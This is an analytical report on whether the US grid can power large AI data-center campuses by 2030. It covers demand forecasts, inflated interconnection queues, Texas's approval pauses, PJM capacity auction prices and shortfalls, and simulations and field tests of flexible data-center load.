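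NERC's total of 5,500 TWh in 2030 is hard to believe. EIA expects the country to use 4,370 TWh in 2027, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. Reaching NERC's total from there would take growth of about 8% a year, compared with the 1.5% EIA expects in 2027. Smith and colleagues calculate that NERC's forecast implies 926 TWh of growth outside data centers, twice the growth they expect from data centers. Perhaps the utilities behind NERC's figures expect far more data centers than LBNL does. Either way, NERC's shrinking reserve margins for 2030 are probably based on more demand than will arrive.

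Gigawatts cause similar confusion. The table converts each energy forecast into average draw, including an older one from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Forecast for 2030 | Energy (TWh) | Average draw (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, low to high | 380–790 | 43–90 |
| LBNL, reference case | 649 | 74 |
| LBNL, full range | 521–843 | 59–96 |
| IEA (2025) | about 430 | 49 |

LBNL estimates that data centers use only about half of their grid connection capacity on average, because they build in spare equipment and need room for maintenance. Its 74 GW of average draw therefore becomes 148 GW of connections:

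$$\frac{649\ \text{TWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \div 0.5 = 148\ \text{GW}.$$

Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that the research firm BNEF expects US data center demand to reach 118 GW by 2030. This is probably not an average over the year, because that would mean using over 1,000 TWh a year, well above LBNL's highest case.

The forecasts still differ after the conversions. The IEA used much the same method as LBNL but older shipment data, and its forecast is a third lower. EPRI's method depends on what developers announce, and *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) describes its estimate as closer to a map of where developers want the grid to expand. LBNL leaves out possible changes in grid power availability, so its forecast is roughly what the chips would use if every buyer could get the power to run them.

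LBNL's reference case implies that average draw will grow by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, which is closer to Grid Strategies' benchmarks than to the utilities' 90 GW. A 5 GW campus running constantly would account for about a tenth of that growth.

### How queues overstate demand

Utilities base their demand forecasts partly on their connection queues, the lists of customers who have asked for service. Applying costs much less than building, so a developer who wants one 1 GW campus may apply in four places and build wherever power is available first, which adds 4 GW to the queues. If two developers each do this while competing to house the same AI company, the queues may show 8 GW. Other applicants have no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a place in line.

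McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that US connection queues hold nine times as much load as will arrive by 2030. Projects that have contracts or are likely to go ahead within 12 months still total twice the expected load. On these figures, those projects make up about 22% of the queue, and about 11% of the queue becomes demand by 2030.

After AEP Ohio, a utility with many data-center customers, introduced a tariff requiring financial commitments from large loads, its connection queue fell from 30.0 GW to 5.64 GW, according to McKinsey. Some of the 24 GW that left the queue may have been real projects that moved to another utility, but most probably were not. The remaining requests, from all applicants combined, total slightly more than a single 5 GW campus would need.

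Texas has the most inflated queue. In October 2025, ERCOT had 143.5 GW of data centers seeking connection (Works in Progress, *Why American data centers can’t plug in*, 2026). By June 2026, the queue for all large loads had reached 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026). In August it passed 474 GW, across more than 1,800 projects (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW. The chair of the state's utility commission has said that much of the requested load will never come.

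In September ERCOT sorted projects for "Batch Zero", its first group study of large customers.

| ERCOT's conditional sorting | Projects | Load (GW) | Share of load | Average project (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 | 13% | 325 |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 | 26% | 809 |
| Excluded from the batch | 373 | 302.2 | 61% | 810 |

These groups contain 496.5 GW, more than the August total, but only 735 projects, so the two counts evidently cover different things. The top tier is the closest thing to a list of committed projects, although places in it are conditional and construction may not have started. Its 13% share is not far from the 19% that survived in Ohio or McKinsey's 22%. Projects in the top tier, which are the closest to connection, are also much smaller on average than the rest. Most are a few hundred megawatts each, which is a bad sign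 for multi-gigawatt campuses.

Even a serious customer's request can overstate how much power it will use. EPRI advises treating announced megawatts as an indicator of planned projects, because new data centers take several years to fill up and their peak draw usually stays well below the stated maximum. A training campus probably uses more of its connection than most data centers, if LBNL is right that training servers are used four times as heavily as those serving users. Queues can also understate demand, because a campus that generates all its own power may never apply for a grid connection.

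### What takes the time

A large customer's request to connect starts with a study. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the network, simulate the hours of heaviest demand and look for lines or transformers that would overload. The study often takes about nine months at some operators.

A study's results may change if a customer earlier in line withdraws. If that customer had agreed to pay for a new transformer, engineers remove it from the model and may have to repeat every later study that relied on it. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Speculative requests therefore delay serious ones because engineers must spend time studying them and may have to redo other studies when they are withdrawn.

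The utility then has to build whatever the study found necessary. A multi-gigawatt campus needs at least one substation, where transformers step the power down from transmission voltage, and sometimes new lines to reach it. Epoch AI allowed up to two years for a large transformer, and McKinsey warns that inflated queues can lengthen the wait for electrical equipment. EPRI says that substations, like lines and power plants, often take many years to plan and build. McKinsey says new high-voltage lines can often take more than a decade.

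A campus beside a strong line with spare capacity could perhaps connect in about three years, allowing nine months for the study and two years for the transformers. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the wait at up to seven years in Northern Virginia, where data centers have used up much of the network's spare capacity.

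Many of the longer delays cited in this debate are for power plants, which wait in a separate queue. Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited 55 months for a connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. The process may have improved since. In October 2026, a FERC official said that connecting a plant takes 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026).

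### The Texas pause

Texas had looked like one of the best places for a large campus, but on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Projects that didn't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more for energization, the final step in connecting to the grid. KERA News estimated that the order could delay about 300 large data centers, though many other projects fell outside it (2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

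A second pause followed on September 21, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centers until ERCOT finished the audit. It also threatened campuses that planned to avoid the grid, because the agency issues the air-pollution permits that gas-fired plants need. For eight weeks, developers in Texas could not count on getting either a grid connection or a permit for their own gas plant.

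The environmental agency had resumed issuing permits by November 16. It soon approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. National Law Review found no notice or order lifting the grid pause as of November 28, although some headlines had announced that the whole freeze was over. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT was still completing the audit in early December, with findings due on December 10, and that the utility commission would discuss it on December 17. By early December, 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had indicated they were open to making their answers public.

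The longer-term risk is political. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. She takes office in January 2027, and lawmakers have already filed several bills to restrict data centers. A campus can still meet a 2030 date after a pause of a few months, but a moratorium that lasts through a legislative session and the rule-writing after it could use up one of the four remaining years.

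Community opposition has also delayed projects elsewhere, and McKinsey counted 4 GW nationwide that developers postponed for this reason in the first quarter of 2026. That is tiny compared with the queues but is the size of one very large campus. A local government that controls land use can stop a site whether its power comes from the grid or from its own turbines.

### Generation or wires

CSIS makes the strongest case that electricity is the tightest limit on American AI. The country has added 172 GW of nameplate capacity since 2010, but by applying PJM's ratings to the national fleet, CSIS estimates that accredited capacity has stagnated and may have fallen, because wind and solar replaced coal plants, which have much higher ratings. This was manageable only while demand was flat. Now every new gigawatt of data centers needs a gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same region, and utilities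 must replace retiring plants before they can serve new customers.

CSIS also reports that developers care more about how soon a site can get power than about the price of that power, and that some could not power the chips they already had. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in getting more electricity sooner, funded the paper. The claim about chips may also be out of date. According to Smith and colleagues, the supply of the silicon dies inside AI chips currently limits the market, which would be surprising if a shortage of electricity were already holding back purchases nationwide.

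The magazine Works in Progress argues that the US has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centers. The queues are first-come, first-served and almost free to join, so they fill with projects that will never be built while valuable ones wait behind them. The magazine proposes auctioning places in faster studies, since developers with real projects would pay more than those with speculative ones. It also notes that utilities build the grid to meet demand in a few peak hours a year. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time.

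AEP Ohio's experience supports the magazine's account of the queues, since a rule change removed four-fifths of the requests without adding any generation. Removing phantom projects frees engineers' time but supplies no electricity, and the remaining projects still need more power than the grid has. ERCOT's top tier of projects alone equals nearly three-quarters of Texas's record demand. *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the consultancy ICF judged that neither ERCOT nor PJM had spare capacity for growth beyond 2027.

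McKinsey's national estimate points the same way. It finds 40 GW of spare capacity from plants that can run on demand and 100 GW of committed additions, against 50 to 75 GW of retirements and 120 GW of demand growth:

$$40 + 100 - (50\ \text{to}\ 75) - 120 = -30\ \text{to}\ {-55}\ \text{GW}.$$

The two arguments overlap more than either source suggests. The longest delays that Works in Progress describes are for power plants, so slow procedure is one cause of the generation shortage. CSIS's best example of a shortage, the seven-year wait in Northern Virginia, could reflect a lack of power lines as easily as a lack of plants. Queue data can't separate these causes because the total counts a project waiting for a transformer the same way as one waiting for a power plant.

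For all the new data centers together, generation in the hours when power is scarcest looks like a tighter limit than transmission. For a single campus, the choice of site matters more than the national balance, because a rich developer can add its own plants, subject to the backlog for gas turbines, but cannot get a new transmission line by 2030 if nobody has begun one. The idle capacity that Works in Progress describes could also help a campus, but only if it is willing to draw less power at the peak. McKinsey reports that data centers have so far been mostly unwilling to do this, partly because the computing is worth far more to them than the electricity costs.

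## Capacity auctions and the price of firm power

Capacity prices in PJM are consistent with its planners' calculation that firm capacity is scarce. PJM buys most of its region's capacity at auction, and the price rose more than ninefold between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 delivery years. In its two latest auctions, PJM couldn't buy enough capacity even at the highest price its rules allow.

### How PJM buys capacity

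In a capacity auction, plant owners promise that their plants will be ready to run throughout a delivery year, from June to the following May, in return for a fixed daily payment for each accredited megawatt. They are paid separately for any electricity they generate. Large customers can also sell capacity by promising to cut their use in an emergency. PJM charges the cost to utilities and other retail suppliers, which recover it from their customers.

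Each seller names a price, and PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until they meet a demand curve that PJM sets. The curve centers on the accredited requirement and slopes downward, so PJM pays more when capacity is short. Its height depends on the estimated cost of building a standard new plant, minus what that plant would earn by selling electricity. Every accepted seller in a zone gets the same price, even if it offered less.

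Since the 2026/27 delivery year, a price cap and floor have overridden parts of the curve. Utility Dive reported that the cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM's board decided in February 2026 to keep both limits for 2028/29 and 2029/30, according to S&P Global (2026). For 2028/29, the cap was $325 per accredited megawatt per day and the floor was $175. PJM fixes the cap per installed megawatt, so the accredited figure changes slightly each year with the standard plant's rating.

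PJM normally holds each auction about three years before delivery to give winning developers time to build. After delays, it held the auction for 2027/28 only about 18 months ahead and the one for 2028/29 about 23 months ahead. It has scheduled the 2029/30 auction for December 9 to 15, 2026.

### The results since 2024/25

The 2027/28 shortfall in the table comes from PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), and the other figures come from its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The margins cover the whole region, including utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction.

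| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Capacity bought (GW, accredited) | Target reserve margin | Margin obtained | Shortfall (MW) | Auction total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 147.5 | 17.7% | 20.4% | none | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 135.7 | 17.8% | 18.5% | none | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 (cap) | 134.2 | 18.6% | 18.9% | none | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 (cap) | 134.5 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 6,517 | 16.4 |
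| 2028/29 | 325.00 (cap) | 138.3 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 6,831 | 16.4 |

Energy-efficiency projects, which PJM then counted as capacity, account for about 6 GW of the almost 12 GW drop in 2025/26. PJM also changed how it accredits plants that year, so the drop does not mean that 12 GW of plants closed.

The region barely met its requirement in 2026/27. Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction* reported that the auction fell 208.7 MW short, but the utilities outside it had 347.7 MW to spare. That left the region 139 MW above its requirement, less than the output of one mid-sized gas plant. A year later it was 6.5 GW short. PJM says such a shortfall means it will operate with thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily that it will be unable to serve everyone.

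Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, he attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46%. These sums include the effect of data centers that exist only in the forecast, so customers are already paying for capacity to serve some campuses that may never open. The price cap also limits how much data centers can add to the bill, so the lower share in the latest auction is not good evidence that their effect on scarcity has weakened.

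PJM's methods may account for some of the increase too. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to set its reserve requirement. They estimate in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026) that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to its own version of the model, and its estimate needs independent checking. If the estimate is right, PJM's shortage is smaller than its prices suggest.

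The auction results are a poor guide to where in the region a campus could connect. Every zone paid $325 for 2028/29 because the whole region was short and the cap applied everywhere. When PJM reran the auction without the cap or floor, the price was $554.72 in most of the region but $776.69 in ComEd's zone in northern Illinois, where import limits are tighter. Paying for capacity helps fund the region's reserves but doesn't give a campus a connection, and a well-placed site may be able to connect even in a year when the region as a whole is short.

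### The bill for a 2 GW campus

A campus that adds 2 GW to PJM's peak needs 0.9401 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt, at the 2028/29 pool requirement. At the latest price, a year of capacity costs

$$2{,}000\ \text{MW} \times 0.9401 \times \$325 \times 365 \approx \$223\ \text{million}.$$

The actual charge would be slightly lower, because PJM bought less than its full requirement and customers pay only for what it bought.

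The same 2 GW would run about 1.18 million H100s, using Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 W of facility power per chip. At an assumed round price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $35 billion, or roughly $7 billion a year over the five-year life that LBNL assumes for AI servers.

| Capacity price ($ per MW-day) | Yearly capacity cost, 2 GW | Share of yearly chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| 28.92 (2024/25) | $20 million | 0.3% |
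| 325.00 (2028/29) | $223 million | 3.2% |
| 554.72 (2028/29, simulated without cap) | $381 million | 5.4% |

The share would be about twice as large if chips cost half as much, and smaller if the table included servers, networks and buildings. The capacity price rise that caused political turmoil in PJM would cost this campus about 3% of what it would spend on chips, though capacity is only one part of an electricity bill. A developer would probably pay far more than that to open a few months earlier.

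The same rise matters much more to a household. A household drawing 3 kW at the regional peak would pay about $28 a month for capacity at the latest price, compared with about $2.50 at the 2024/25 price. New Jersey bills rose by a similar amount in June 2025, by $22.67 to $28.02 a month. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant* reports that the state's utility board called capacity prices the "main driver" of those increases.

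High prices are therefore a poor way to ration power between households and AI developers, and at the cap they can't ration it at all. If another 2 GW campus enters the forecast, the price stays at $325 and the shortfall grows by 1.9 GW.

### Why high prices have brought few new plants

PJM bought 3.7 GW more accredited capacity for 2028/29 than for the year before, but only 525 MW of its purchases came from new plants and upgrades. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for existing plants and owners who had held capacity back. Offers from customers willing to cut their use fell by about 280 MW. In Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy argued that the system fails to attract new plants or more flexible customers.

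Timing explains much of this. According to PJM, gas turbines and the transformers that connect them to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from 18 months, and developing a standard new plant takes 44 months, up from 24. If an auction is held 23 months before the capacity is due, a developer who waits to win it before deciding to build cannot finish in time. PJM says gigawatt-scale data center loads, by contrast, can appear within 12 to 18 months.

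However, the first high price came in the summer of 2024, so a plant started then could have been ready by June 2028, when the latest delivery year begins. PJM bought only 317 MW from entirely new generation for that year, which suggests that few developers started building in 2024. One reason is that the auction fixes the price for a single year, while PJM estimates that a new plant costs about $2.5 billion and takes roughly five years to build. Investors therefore have to guess what PJM will pay in the 2030s. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because data-center growth is uncertain and PJM keeps considering major changes to the market.

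The price cap makes new plants less profitable, but in PJM's simulation of the latest auction without it, the total cost rose by $13.3 billion and capacity by only 77 MW. The simulation reuses the offers that sellers made under the cap, though, and some developers may not have offered plants that needed more than $325. The cap's effect on long-term investment could be larger. PJM also warns that owners may sell their capacity to neighboring regions when prices there are higher.

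High prices can't quickly undo the damage done by slow grid connections. Most new plants due by June 2027 applied to PJM between 2015 and 2021, when capacity prices were low. PJM says it has since fixed its queue and that the main obstacles are now equipment and local permits. It has an interest in saying so, because critics blame the queue for the shortage, but its figures give the claim some support. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements. Since 2020, developers have also abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas.

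### The backstop procurement

In January 2026, the governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council set out principles for dealing with the shortage. PJM's board ordered a special purchase of new capacity the same month, although existing rules didn't require one until three consecutive auctions had fallen well short, and only one auction had by then.

PJM filed its plan with FERC on July 31, with an initial target of 6.8 GW, equal to the latest shortfall. According to National Law Review, PJM would sign commitments of up to 15 years and pay each winner its own bid, up to an average of $555 per megawatt-day. This addresses the investor's problem by offering a price up to 70% above the ordinary cap and a term up to fifteen times as long. But the plants don't have to be in service until the 2032/33 delivery year, so the purchase may do little for a campus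 that needs firm service in 2030.

It is also small compared with what developers want. When PJM asked for information about the backstop, 21 organizations submitted 47 large-load projects averaging about 850 MW, or roughly 40 GW in total, and most wanted firm service (PJM, 2026).

The main dispute has been over who pays. On September 29, a day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted much of the plan but suspended it for five months, partly because the charges might not apply to large loads already included in PJM's baseline forecast. The Department of Energy then urged PJM to make sure that large loads, not households, bear the cost (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

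PJM filed an amended version on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) says the charges would be based on each zone's growth in firm large load between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29. PJM would still charge the utilities and suppliers in that zone rather than billing data centers directly, so households there would be protected only if retail rates pass the cost on to the data centers. Bidding would run from March 1 to 28, 2027, with results on May 10.

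There may be much less to buy by then. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the target could fall to as little as 630 MW because utilities have cut their large-load forecasts, according to Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If that happens, the shortfall that helped to justify a federal intervention will have shrunk by over 90%, mostly because of lower forecasts rather than new power plants.

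Bowring proposes removing data centers from the regular auction. They would contract for their own generation or, if they couldn't, buy capacity through separate auctions with 15-year contracts, so other customers would no longer pay for forecasts that turn out wrong. Consumer advocates from five states asked FERC on November 27 to postpone the December auction until PJM removed data centers from its forecast or FERC ruled on their complaint. PJM's board had already refused to delay the auction, arguing that buying less capacity would hurt reliability, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*.

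### Texas has no capacity auction

ERCOT does not buy capacity years ahead. Texas plants earn their money by selling electricity and short-term reserves, and investors build when they expect enough hours of very high prices, which can reach about $5,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage. At that price, a plant would need about 24 hours of full output to collect what PJM pays in a year for one accredited megawatt:

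$$\frac{\$325 \times 365}{\$5{,}000\ \text{per MWh}} \approx 24\ \text{MWh per MW}.$$

A campus in Texas therefore pays no capacity charge like PJM's, though its supplier faces the risk of price spikes. ERCOT also has no capacity auction that could fall short, so the lack of a Texas equivalent to the 6.8 GW shortfall doesn't mean Texas has spare capacity. Large customers also have different incentives, because a campus can avoid much of the cost of scarcity by pausing its computers when that cost is concentrated in a few dozen very expensive hours.

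## Hourly simulations and field tests of flexible demand

Pausing computers when power is scarcest might also help a campus get connected to the grid. Utilities build the grid to meet demand in a few peak hours a year, so a flexible load, which agrees to draw less from the grid in those hours, may fit where a firm load would not.

### Room below the peak

A load-duration curve shows how much room a region's grid has below peak demand. Planners make one by sorting the region's demand in all 8,760 hours of a year from highest to lowest. The curve drops steeply at first, because only a few very hot or very cold hours come close to the peak, and then slopes gently through the remaining hours.

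Suppose a region's record demand is 100 GW and it can serve no more than that. A 5 GW campus that runs constantly adds 5 GW to demand in every hour, so with firm service the region must prepare for 105 GW. A flexible campus only has to reduce its use when everyone else uses more than 95 GW. If they use 97 GW, the campus cuts 2 GW and keeps 3 GW. If they use 100 GW, it cuts all 5 GW.

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, applied this reasoning to 22 balancing areas that account for 95% of peak demand in the contiguous US. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024. For each area, they treated the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand of those nine years as the most the grid could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load and counted everything above the limit as curtailment. If $D_h$ is existing demand in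 hour $h$, $L$ the new load and $P_h$ the seasonal limit, the curtailment rate for a year is

$$\frac{\sum_h \max(0,\ D_h + L - P_h)}{8{,}760 \times L}.$$

The campus can make a required cut in its draw from the grid by computing less, moving work elsewhere or running its own generators. The researchers averaged the rate over the nine years and looked for the new load that produced each chosen rate.

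| Curtailment rate | New load nationwide (GW) | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

Even the lowest figure, 76 GW, exceeds the 52 GW of growth in data centers' average draw projected between 2024 and 2030 in LBNL's reference case. At the 0.25% rate, PJM could take 13.3 GW, MISO 11.6 GW, SPP 7.7 GW, ERCOT 6.5 GW and the Southern Company area, which includes Georgia, 6.4 GW. In theory, each has room for a 5 GW campus.

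A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours a year without any grid power. Most cuts are partial, so they are spread over 85 hours and average about a quarter of the new load. The new load could keep at least half its power in 88% of those hours and at least three-quarters in 60%.

Companies that sell flexible computing tend to treat this average cut as a maximum. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that cutting power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of data centers. NVIDIA (2026) repeated the 100 GW figure in a joint announcement with the software company Emerald AI. These numbers resemble the 0.5% case, but 25% is the average cut in that case. The cut is deeper in 40% of the affected hours, and in a record hour, by the study's definition, the new load must draw no grid power. There would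 be far less room for a campus that can never cut more than a quarter of its power, unless the grid used some of its reserves to serve the rest.

### Reserves, cold spells and crowding

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn that it is not an accurate measure of how much load the grid could add. They left out transmission, so their estimate could show enough power for an area even if the lines into a particular site would overload.

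The study also leaves out plant breakdowns. Demand now comes close to its record in only a few hours a year, so a serious breakdown causes a shortage only if it happens in one of those hours. If flexible campuses use the spare capacity below the peak, total demand will be at the limit in all 85 curtailed hours and close to it in many others. The study applies the summer limit even in April, May, September and October, when owners take many plants offline for maintenance.

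The study answers this objection by noting that it limits demand to past levels and that grids keep a reserve margin above those levels. This is less convincing now that PJM's last two auctions have fallen short of the target margin. A better answer is that a contract can let the grid operator cut the campus's power whenever supply is short, whatever the cause. The campus would then add little risk, but its power would probably be cut more than a calculation based on demand alone predicts.

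The short average length of the cuts may also be misleading, because PJM expects most of its shortfalls during winter cold spells, when cuts could last much longer. A campus with enough battery capacity for a two-hour cut may not have enough for a sixteen-hour one.

The headroom is also a total for everyone. If flexible load in PJM grows from 13.3 to 17.8 GW, the average curtailment rate doubles from 0.25% to 0.5%. If the latecomers had to absorb all the additional cuts, their rate would be

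$$\frac{17.8 \times 0.5\% - 13.3 \times 0.25\%}{17.8 - 13.3} \approx 1.2\%.$$

New firm customers also use up headroom because they raise the existing load curve. In Texas, the top tier of ERCOT's Batch Zero contains 66.4 GW of projects, compared with 14.7 GW of headroom even at a 1% curtailment rate. Flexibility might therefore be well worth it for an early campus but not for the tenth.

### Six sites on a real network

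*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) filled the largest gap by simulating the transmission network hour by hour. The researchers, from Princeton University and the companies Camus and encoord, modeled a 500 MW data center at six real sites in one PJM utility's territory, one site at a time. They gave the sites animal names to hide their locations. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

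| Site | Firm grid capacity (MW) | Hours a year above it | Longest event (hours) | Deepest cut (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 | 7 | 4 | 109 |
| Whale | 322 | 11 | 4 | 113 |
| Pony | 314 | 13 | 5 | 121 |
| Hare | 154 | 35 | 16 | 281 |
| Shark and Snake | 500 | 0 | none | none |

These limits come only from transmission lines. The team estimated that regional generation shortages would add about 32 hours a year, in two or three events lasting up to 16 hours each. Grid power was still available in more than 99% of hours. With flexible service and its own contracts for new capacity, the data center could reach full operation in about two years. The team assumed that major transmission upgrades take five to seven years, so this would be three to five years sooner than waiting for them.

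The results support Norris and colleagues on the number of hours but not on the length of events. They also suggest that modest flexibility replaces few power plants. In the team's model, each gigawatt of firm data center load required 2.17 GW of new nameplate capacity, and making 20% of that load flexible avoided only 273 MW of it, or about 13%. The data center also had to find accredited capacity for the firm part of its load. Hare could do this entirely through outside contracts, but its 154 MW of firm service relied on nearly 2 GW of solar farms because PJM gives solar so little capacity credit.

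Multiplying these results by six would misrepresent a 3 GW campus. Hare's firm capacity depends on the nearby lines, so it would still be 154 MW, or about 5% of the campus's demand. The utility would therefore have to curtail the campus far more often than 35 hours a year. Two of the sites are only about 10 miles apart, so campuses at both might overload the same lines. Shark and Snake are better models for a very large campus because they sit next to 500-kilovolt lines and large power plants, but the team tested them only up to 500 MW.

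### The cost to a training run

For a training run that lasts 300 days, a curtailment rate of 0.25% costs

$$0.0025 \times 300 \times 24 = 18\ \text{hours}$$

of full output. A developer would hardly notice this in a run of ten months. However, the calculation assumes that computing slows exactly in proportion to the power cut, and a large training run may not behave that way. The chips work in step and regularly exchange results, so if the operator slows a quarter of them, the rest wait. The operator can instead slow all of them evenly, remove some machines and rearrange the job, or pause the whole run. If it pauses in every affected hour, however small the cut, the loss is about four times as large.

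| Curtailment rate | Loss if computing slows in proportion (hours) | Loss if the run stops in every affected hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 18 | 70 |
| 0.5% | 36 | 145 |
| 1% | 72 | 301 |

Stopping and restarting takes time too. Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can resume. With a few minutes' notice, the operator can save one before the cut. Without notice, the run may lose everything computed since the last checkpoint. Eighty-five hours in cuts of 1.7 hours is about 50 interruptions a year, or 41 in 300 days. If we assume for illustration that each wastes half an hour, the run loses another 20 hours. The pattern that Brancucci and colleagues found for generation shortages would disrupt a training run less, because two or three long pauses require few restarts. Idle chips, networks and cooling still draw some electricity during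 a pause, which reduces the power saved.

Still, these losses are small compared with the cost of waiting for firm service. The chips for a 2 GW campus cost roughly $7 billion a year, under the assumptions used earlier for PJM's capacity bill. Losing 0.25% of their output wastes about $18 million a year, while connecting a month late wastes about $580 million. Even the largest loss in the table, 301 hours, is less than two weeks. A developer who could connect a year earlier should accept any of these terms, unless another site offers firm power just as soon.

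Batteries or generators can also carry the load so that the run doesn't stop. Replacing 1 GW for 1.7 hours takes 1.7 GWh, well within the capacity of a 1 GW four-hour battery. Replacing it for 16 hours takes 16 GWh, equivalent to 4 GW of four-hour batteries, so long events favor generators. Generators can run as long as their fuel and air permits allow, although the cold that causes a power shortage may also interrupt gas supplies. Brancucci and colleagues chose a mixture for Hare: roughly 150 MW of four-hour batteries, 50 to 60 MW of gas generators, and computers that could cut their load by 25% for up to 20 hours a year. A campus that already plans on-site generation could get this flexibility for fairly little beyond the cost of that generation.

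### Tests on real computers

Emerald AI, which sells software for adjusting the power use of data centers, has run the best-documented tests. In May 2025 it tested the software on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial data center in Phoenix. Colangelo and colleagues report that two local utilities asked for a 25% cut in power lasting three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The software achieved this on two days of high demand by pausing jobs, giving them fewer chips or capping each chip's power. All 212 jobs across 33 experiments stayed within their agreed slowdowns.

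The test conditions were favorable. At 400 W each, the chips drew at most about 100 kW, and the team measured only their power, not the whole building's. It had also profiled each job in advance. More importantly, it labeled all the pre-training jobs, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, as the most flexible work, which the software could slow by up to 50%. A company racing to finish its best model would probably give that run the highest priority. Pre-training was also more sensitive to moderate power caps than the other kinds of work, and the largest pre-training job used 64 chips.

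A second trial, in London, was harder. EPRI dates it to December 2025, when grid partners sent 22 requests over five days to a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 130 kW cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets, although the software didn't know which jobs would start or finish next. In a surprise emergency, the cluster cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed low-priority ones, which a campus devoted to one training run would not have.

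Williams and colleagues also moved 10% of the live user traffic at a cluster in Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. Services that answer users can be shifted this way because they can run in many places. A training run that needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips is much harder to move for a few hours.

Other companies have published less detail. CPower (2026) announced that a cluster of Supermicro servers with Nvidia chips had cut its electricity use by up to 75% in response to grid signals, but did not give the cluster's size or the length of the cut. Google has longer operating experience. Norris and colleagues list Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast among the places where it has delayed non-urgent computing when the grid was under stress. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that extended this practice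 to machine-learning work. It has since joined Nvidia and Emerald AI in an alliance to promote flexible data centers, which *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) presents as a way to get faster and larger grid connections.

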